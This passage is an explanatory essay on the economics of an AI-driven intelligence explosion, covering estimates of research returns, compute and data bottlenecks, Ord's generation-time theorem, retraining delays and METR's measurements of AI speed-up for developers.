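Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI did all the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before (2^(−0.39)). They start from an estimate that software alone doubles training efficiency every four and a half months. Progress would then be ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at the 2026 pace would take about five weeks.

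A λ of 1.40 is high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, while economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio λ/β stays the same, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months. That is slower but still very fast, so the conclusion depends much less on the high λ than on r. With an r of 0.7, the bottom of the range for computer vision, the pace would fall from the start and never become ten times as fast.

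The calculation also requires r to stay above 1 while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson argue that software probably has a lot of room to improve. They roughly estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while training the largest models of early 2025 took almost 10^26. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be nearly a hundredfold gain, and they expect the gap to be larger for the first AI systems that can do all AI research, because those will use more training compute. There is no evidence that the brain is the limit, but nobody knows how far above 1 r would stay as software improved.

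The formula can't hold for much longer than those 17 months, because on the same assumptions software efficiency becomes infinite about two months later. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models on growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question. The models also imply that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress almost at once, but some problems have to be solved one after another.

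### Feedback through chips

Compute doesn't have to stay fixed. If companies keep adding chips, so that C grows at a steady rate n, an r below 1 no longer means that progress slows to a crawl. The growth of software efficiency settles at

g = λn / (β − λ)

With λ = 0.375 and β = 0.5, software efficiency grows three times as fast as compute when AI does the research. If human researchers did the work and their number grew as fast as compute, software efficiency would grow only 0.75 times as fast as compute. Using AI researchers would therefore make progress four times as fast in the long run, but growth would still be exponential.

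AI could also make compute grow faster. The earliest models of the feedback loop relied on this. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a version in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short one from 1996 by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems that run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The argument assumes that chips can be manufactured as fast as AI can design them, and that designing them never gets harder.

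Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI can improve AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. Forethought expects the software loop to be automated first and chip production last. The software loop has the shortest delay, because a company only has to train a new model, while expanding chip production means building factories. If the software loop can't sustain an acceleration alone, it might do so combined with chip design, or with both chip design and chip production.

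The returns to chip research look high. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's estimate that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be too high, since chips also got cheaper through mass production and practice. They also measure the effect of all research spending, including laboratories and equipment, so adding AI researchers alone would achieve less.

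In the simplest model with both loops, their returns add up. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, and each doubling of research effort produces 0.75 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. Both increase the number of AI researchers the hardware can run, so the workforce doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of effort. That is enough for progress to accelerate, though neither loop would be enough alone.

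But the extra computing power arrives only after manufacturers make the new chips and companies install them. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, whereas a company can use better AI software for research almost immediately.

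## Compute, data and tasks that resist automation

An r above 1 brings lasting acceleration only if research labour is the sole bottleneck. AI systems that do research also need chips for experiments, data for training new models and perhaps people for some tasks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how a shortage of human labour or compute can weaken the link between better AI and faster research.

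### Compute for experiments

A researcher usually has to test an idea for a better training method by training at least a small model. If AI produces a thousand times as many ideas while a company's supply of chips stays the same, most of the ideas will have to wait, unless the researchers also get better at choosing which ones to test. The company also has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

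How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Economists estimate it from how companies respond when prices change. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, companies use six times as much compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 1 they use twice as much, and with an elasticity of 0 they use the same amount. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is worth little without more of the other.

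Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two methods gave opposite answers.

The first version treats all research compute as a single input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the elasticity comes out at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, AI researchers could make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them better.

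The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. On this account, companies bought more compute because bigger models required bigger experiments, not because compute could replace researchers. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

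Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 data points, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is doubtful because adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the elasticity, which shouldn't have happened if that estimate were right.

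An elasticity of exactly 1 is a natural middle case, and it is the one that Ho and Whitfill used to correct their estimates of r. Let E be the compute available for experiments and L the research labour. Then

research effort = E^γ × L^(1−γ)

In a competitive market, γ equals compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. If E is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 26%. The condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to

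r × (1 − γ) > 1

so r now has to be above 3. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the very top of the range for language models still passes the threshold.

| Elasticity between researchers and experiments | What acceleration requires | Outcome with r between 1.2 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (first estimate, 2.58) | r above 1 | Progress accelerates |
| Exactly 1, with compute at two thirds of spending | r above 3 | Progress slows down |
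| Below 1 (second estimate, about 0) | Ideas get easier to find, so β is below 0 | Progress slows down |

Whitfill and Wu find the last requirement implausible because it would let a constant number of human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI.

Counting compute as part of research effort can also lower r before this correction. Ho and Whitfill made another estimate using OpenAI's spending on staff and compute instead of author counts. By this measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency tripled, which gives an r of 0.95. Dividing that by three leaves about 0.3.

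These conditions concern the long run. In the middle case, a thousand times as much research labour on the same chips would still raise research effort tenfold, a very large one-time gain. With an elasticity near 0, the extra labour would add almost nothing.

Researchers don't have to test every idea at full scale, though. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change the outcome, because the number of experiments still can't keep growing. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient software isn't enough, since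 it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only small gains in small runs, so a small test could have made it look unimportant. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

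### Data and fast feedback

Language models first learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

AI companies have partly got around this by having models produce their own training data and keeping only the answers that a program has checked. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that this works in mathematics and coding because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Games are the extreme case because the rules alone determine who has won, which let DeepMind's AlphaZero master chess in four hours by playing against itself.

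In biology, a model may generate a thousand molecules in an hour, but somebody then has to make them and test them in cells, animals or patients. The results arrive slowly, cost money and contain errors, so a company cannot run billions of practice attempts, however many chips it has.

AI research itself mostly gives fast feedback, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model improves. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. Patel thinks both fields contain many overlooked improvements that a persistent enough researcher would find.

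The comparison holds better for some parts of AI research than for others. A program can tell within seconds whether new code runs faster, but no program can check whether a research question was worth asking. Finding out whether a training method still helps in the largest models requires a large training run, so a shortage of compute limits feedback there.

Data may therefore limit the breadth of an intelligence explosion more than its speed. AI could become far better at software and mathematics while its knowledge of biology grew only as fast as laboratories could supply results. People who expect a fast and general explosion reply that automated researchers would soon invent a way for AI to learn from as few examples as humans need. That would remove the limit, but Transformer's article says it will probably take a new approach to AI, and past rates of improvement are a poor guide to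 when one will be found.

The estimates of r have a related gap, because nobody knows how much of the past progress in AI software came from better data. If much of it did, and people had to write or select that data, then replacing programmers with AI would not reproduce all of the progress.

### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, 90 for writing code and running analyses and 10 for deciding what to test. If AI does the coding and analysis instantly, people still need 10 hours to decide what to test, so the project speeds up at most tenfold, however many AI systems work on it.

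This is complementarity again, now between tasks instead of between labour and experiments. The tenfold limit assumes that tasks can't replace each other at all, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0. Usually they can to some extent. A team with unlimited programmers can try ten designs instead of thinking hard about which one to build, for instance. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and AI labour is unlimited, the most that research effort can rise is

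(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets σ at 0.61, which raises the ceiling for 90% automation from 10 times to about 370 times. A factor of 10 comes from people moving to the remaining tenth of the tasks, and a further factor of 37 comes from abundant AI work partly replacing theirs. The table also includes two other values of σ that economists have used in models of AI-driven growth.

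| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times | 1,070 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times | 1.1 million times |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, and no one has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli took a value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of automation, which allows values from 0.17 to 0.83.

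Reaching the ceiling also takes an enormous amount of AI labour. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives a 68-fold rise in research effort when AI supplies 100 times as much labour as the human staff, and a 207-fold rise at 1,000 times as much.

It isn't clear which tasks will be automated last. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. The next model could complete tasks like these. Choosing research directions may be harder to automate, because the results take longer to judge.

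### Tadepalli's two conditions

The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks. If σ is 0.61, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by another 370. An explosion can therefore happen even if people are always needed for some tasks, as long as their share of the work shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli's model makes this precise by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, α. Efficiency, ν, is how much work each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

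1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = cA^η

When A rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%, and efficiency rises by η%. The number of people, L, and the compute for running AI researchers, Z, are both fixed, so the supply of AI labour is X = νZ. People and AI together produce research effort R. As long as AI labour isn't spread too thinly over its tasks,

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

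R then enters the usual idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios are both above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

The efficiency returns play the same part as r in the simpler model. They are the number of times AI labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of research. The lower of the two returns determines the long-run outcome.

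If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. For example, ten thousand AI researchers might learn to do every task, but there would still be only ten thousand of them, and their problems would keep getting harder.

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divided the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. To estimate the capability returns, he used METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. He calculated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting estimate of the capability returns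 is 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from the range that published evidence supports.

| Returns | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

49% of the simulations end in an explosion. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before AI did much of the research.

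The rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Half of Tadepalli's figure comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed level on a science test, which implies a 3.2-fold improvement each year after allowing for cheaper hardware. That improvement alone would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 depended on using more compute. That factor alone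 would put the efficiency returns at only 0.1. This is probably too low even if compute stays fixed, since companies already have enough chips to benefit from many innovations that only work at a large scale.

The capability estimate is less certain than it looks. The 60% figure depends on how research work is spread over long and short tasks, and Tadepalli estimated that spread from only 15 METR tasks longer than four hours. If he had included every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns would fall to about 1.4. If tasks also couldn't replace each other at all, the returns would fall to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research tasks.

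The largest omission from Tadepalli's model is compute for experiments, which he names as one of the biggest potential obstacles. Combining his figures with Ho and Whitfill's correction shows roughly how much it matters. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. If that compute is held fixed, with an elasticity of 1, the returns fall to a third of that, about 0.27. The even odds in his simulations therefore apply only if AI researchers can largely make up for a lack of experiments.

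The model can also understate AI's effect. It would treat AI that chose research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task, even if the AI's judgement were worth more than any number of ordinary researchers.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In a guest post on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He calls his calibration tentative, and expects AI to improve very quickly anyway. His threshold is close to what METR calls "self-sustaining acceleration". A loop below that threshold can still make progress faster than it would be without AI.

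Part of Naam's evidence is that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026, its models finished 86% of research tasks of under 15 minutes without help. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Naam, extrapolating from benchmark scores, would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do so on tasks of about four hours. This is good evidence that AI was far from doing all of the research by then. It is weak evidence about r, which concerns what happens once AI does the work, and about how fast the gap is closing. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours.

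His figures on research activity are more relevant to the loop. Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Under a constant power law, each doubling of AI use would have brought 7% more experiments. We would expect such a small gain if chips limit the number of experiments. But the count doesn't show whether the experiments were better chosen, and AI researchers could replace compute only by choosing them better.

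Naam also relies on diminishing returns, as do the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude from their model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, since every model discussed here already assumes them.

If the threshold is 1, Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, which can be compared with the other estimates.

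| Estimate | Strength of the loop (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, compute ignored | 1.2–1.9 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency returns | 1.07 |
| Ho and Whitfill, experiment compute fixed | 0.3–0.6 |
| Tadepalli, experiment compute fixed | 0.27 |
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 |

Naam's conclusion that the loop can't sustain itself agrees with the estimates that hold experiment compute fixed, but the size of the gap differs. In those estimates, the loop is roughly two to four times too weak. Getting as low as 0.1 requires a figure like the one from Gundlach and colleagues. Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, also take a different view, writing that the productivity gains from AI had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it. A shortfall of two to four times is small compared with the uncertainty about how far labour can replace experiments, which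 could remove the shortfall or make it much larger.

In his follow-up, Naam also disputes the assumption that very large numbers of AI researchers would be useful. Chan and colleagues' calculation implies that doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews on teams of AI agents, adding agents helped much less with hard problems. The gains were roughly logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents brought about the same improvement as the last, or a smaller one. If research worked like this, going from 1 million AI researchers to 2 million would speed it up by only 5%. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.07 and, with β at 0.5, an r of 0.14.

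But these experiments measured how much extra agents help to solve one hard problem, and an AI company has thousands of separate problems. Naam accepts that independent jobs can scale in direct proportion to the number of workers. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a large team of agents can make a major discovery, but it doesn't show how much longer 1,000 agents would have needed.

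## How long each round of improvement takes

However many AI researchers a company has, they can't use a better AI system until the company has trained it. The smooth model, with its threshold of r = 1, leaves out this delay, so every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. AI finds a better method, the company builds a new system with it, and the next round starts from a higher level. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and argues that it largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

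In many feedback loops, the rounds are so short that their length doesn't matter. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length, and a smooth curve describes the increase well. But rounds of AI improvement can take months or years.

### Rounds of fixed length

Suppose a company completes a round of improvement every six months, and each round adds the square of the current level of technology, A. If A starts at 1, the first round raises it to 2 (1 + 1), the second to 6 (2 + 4) and the third to 42 (6 + 36). After six rounds, or three years, A is about 11 trillion. Under the continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A² with time counted in rounds, A reaches infinity after only six months.

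The version with rounds never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gains are, and even if the rounds get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

Shrinking doubling times don't change this. In the example, A doubles once in the first round, which takes six months. In the sixth round, A grows by a factor of about 3.3 million, which is nearly 22 doublings at an average of eight days each. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero while the generation time stays at six months.

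### Ord's theorem

If rounds keep getting shorter, infinitely many of them can fit into a finite time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on the amounts they add to A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without bound

The curve then has a vertical asymptote, a date it approaches ever more steeply and never crosses. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and if the second fails, A never rises above some finite level, even after infinitely many rounds.

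| Length of rounds, in years | Effect of each round (A starts at 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Squares A | Never infinite |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Squares A | Never infinite |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Adds 1 | Infinite after 2 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Adds 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on | A reaches 4 after 2 years |

In the second row, the rounds shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total length to stay finite. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … passes 5 after 83 rounds and 10 after 12,367, and it eventually passes every number. In the third row, infinitely many rounds fit within two years, so adding the same small amount each round is enough for unlimited growth in that time. Progress speeds up if each round adds more or takes less time, but it can become infinitely fast within a finite time only if the rounds get shorter and shorter.

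### Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor

In the simplest version of Solomonoff's loop, AI researchers run on the computers they design, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Each doubling uses half the time left before the four-year mark, so the total never exceeds four years.

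Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Length without a floor | Finished after | Length with a floor | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 4 times | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 8 times | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
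| 4th | 16 times | 3 months | 45 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 3 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 1.4 days | 47.95 months | 3 months | 63 months |
| 20th | 1 million times | 2 minutes | Just under 48 months | 3 months | 93 months |

The two columns are identical for almost four years. After that, growth with the floor settles into four doublings a year, a steep but ordinary exponential of 16-fold a year. Progress can be fast even with a floor, because its speed also depends on the gain per round. If each three-month round brought a tenfold gain, progress would be 10,000-fold a year.

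Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and would fall faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. The model reached infinity after 4.6 years if the yearly budget could initially buy AI equal to the whole community of computer scientists, after 11.1 years with a tenth of that budget, and after 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff added that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He expected the scientific community to grow at least 100-fold in the 11-year case.

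In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest assumptions under which computing power would still become infinite. He started with computers that produce the knowledge needed to build faster computers. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because each computer gets faster and the number of computers grows too, it reaches infinity at a finite date. The same boundary appears in the theorem. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds last 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which adds up to about 1.6 times the length of the first round. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total has no limit.

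### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Some growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, and the double exponential is the simplest example. A quantity that grows exponentially gains digits at a steady rate. Under a double exponential, the number of digits itself grows exponentially. In the squaring example, A has 2 digits after three rounds (42), 4 after four rounds (1,806), 7 after five and 14 after six. The number of digits is still finite at every date, so A never becomes infinite.

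Smooth models produce growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time only in a very narrow range of cases. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, but squaring the term in brackets makes x reach infinity in finite time. The power-law equation used in most recent work cannot produce a double exponential.

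Ord shows, however, that the middle class is the normal result when rounds of improvement have a minimum length. It occurs whenever the gain per round grows more than in proportion to A. In the earlier example, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.5, and software efficiency doubles in the first year. The smooth equation gives infinite efficiency after about 6.3 years. If the same equation sets the gain in each six-month round, efficiency by then is only about 180 times its starting level. Growth is still faster than exponential, and after ten years efficiency has risen about 15 million-fold. An r above 1 therefore still means acceleration, but the dates smooth models give for an explosion are too early if rounds take months.

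Real companies run many projects at once, and their researchers keep working while a model trains. A smooth model with a built-in delay still behaves much like one with separate rounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number, R, for AI research, which compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from cycle to cycle. More researchers and compute make it grow faster, but only up to a growth rate of (log R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. At that limit, the effect is multiplied by R once per cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much the company spends.

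Burtsev also finds that fast progress can occur with R below 1, and that R just above 1 would be hard to detect because the extra growth is very slow at first.

### How long actual rounds take

The fastest loop changes only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. But the model stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. The agent might find a better way to divide up a task, for instance, but after a while rearranging the work can't fix the mistakes that remain.

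Training a new model takes much longer. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more, and Forethought's researchers estimated in 2025 that one to two years passed between new frontier models. Companies can shorten the round by repeatedly improving a model after its main training instead of starting from scratch. More efficient training also lets them reach the same capability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

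Loops that involve chip manufacturing or new factories are slower still. Ord's longest example is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. He thinks this would take decades.

Since these loops run at the same time, progress doesn't have a single generation time. A company can use the fast loops while it waits for the slow ones. How much this helps depends on how far a model can improve before it needs new training or new chips, and nobody has measured that.

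### Whether retraining would block an explosion

The most obvious version of the objection is that every new generation of AI models needs a long training run. Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

He starts from how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. His rough median, without retraining, is five. With retraining included, the company must also halve the length of its training runs to double the pace. It can use one doubling of training efficiency for this, because an equally capable model then needs half as much compute and the same chips can train it in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, which makes the acceleration about 20% slower.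 In a more extreme case, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their figures imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Applying the same rule adds one doubling for retraining, which raises the 2.6 to 3.6 and the 17 months to roughly 23.

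Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model that calculates the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite. When AI takes over the research in this model, software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
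| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining doubles or triples the total time. The delay exceeds 20% because the spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over suddenly, while training runs are still long. If automation came gradually, companies would already have shortened their runs. If training runs initially take 100 days, Forethought considers an intelligence explosion in under ten months unlikely, unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

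The estimate rests on two assumptions that could fail. The first is that training remains easy to split across many chips, since otherwise a more efficient method would not finish proportionally sooner. The second is that training runs can shrink towards zero length, which the model requires for software efficiency to become infinite. Ord considers this very unlikely. Davidson's result therefore shows that progress could accelerate at first despite retraining, but not that it could keep accelerating indefinitely.

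Software would probably run out of room for improvement before training runs shrank from 100 days to one day, unless companies chose to spend more of their gains on shorter runs. If each halving of training time takes six doublings of efficiency, that reduction would take about 40 doublings, or a trillionfold gain.

### Ceilings

Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. But AI progress could stop well below that level. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its chips inefficiently. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. A weak starting system might also be unable to get past some early obstacle, so two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels.

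A minimum time for each round of improvement would explain why growth might speed up while AI takes over research, then settle at a higher constant rate until it levels off near the ceiling. For example, if each round brings a 30% gain and rounds shrink from a year to a month, yearly growth rises from 1.3-fold to 23-fold.

This path depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain, which Ord considers plausible but doesn't prove. If rounds had a minimum length and each added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. According to the summary of his podcast interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord also thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

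### Which measure of intelligence goes to infinity

If a measure has an asymptote at some date, so does its logarithm, but a broader measure may not. For example, if software efficiency became infinite, a company could run any AI program at no cost, but the program might still be poor at work that no one can check automatically, because current training methods depend on such checks. The asymptote in efficiency would be the date when one kind of problem disappeared, while general ability stayed finite.

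METR's time horizon has the same weakness. A model with an infinite horizon would complete every task of the kinds in the test without fail, but Ord notes that it could still be unable to keep learning from experience or to learn from few examples. Much better systems might also be possible, which would do harder versions of the same tasks with far less compute. A long horizon would not by itself shorten the rounds of AI research either, since it measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, not how fast the model works.

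The theorem also implies that no finite stretch of data can show whether an asymptote lies ahead, unless one assumes a particular formula, because the answer depends on all the later rounds. For example, if some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on forever, its growth would be super-exponential but it would never reach infinity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

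## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI agents now do part of the research at the companies that build them, so the feedback loop can be studied with measurements as well as theory. These measurements are still rough. METR found in 2025 that people who use AI every day can misjudge how much it speeds them up.

### METR's trial with software developers

Early that year METR ran a randomised controlled trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The figures below come from the trial's abstract, as reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

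| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

In METR's trial, a task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. METR looked at 20 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown, including the size of the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. It concluded that the design of the experiment was unlikely to be the main reason.

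The slowdown is now out of date, since it concerns a few people who knew their code very well and models that newer ones have long overtaken. The gap between what people believed and what was measured matters more today, because AI companies still rely heavily on asking their staff.

METR wanted to measure the effect again with later models. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) writes that developers' preference for using AI had ruled out another randomised trial by 2026. Such a trial needs people to do some tasks without AI. If those who benefit most refuse, it will underestimate how useful AI is.

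Surveys are easier to run. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI at work. Kwa puts the speed-up they reported at around twofold. If they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5, as the developers studied in 2025 did, the real speed-up would be about 1.3-fold. But nobody knows whether people still make the same error now that they have more practice with AI.

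### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

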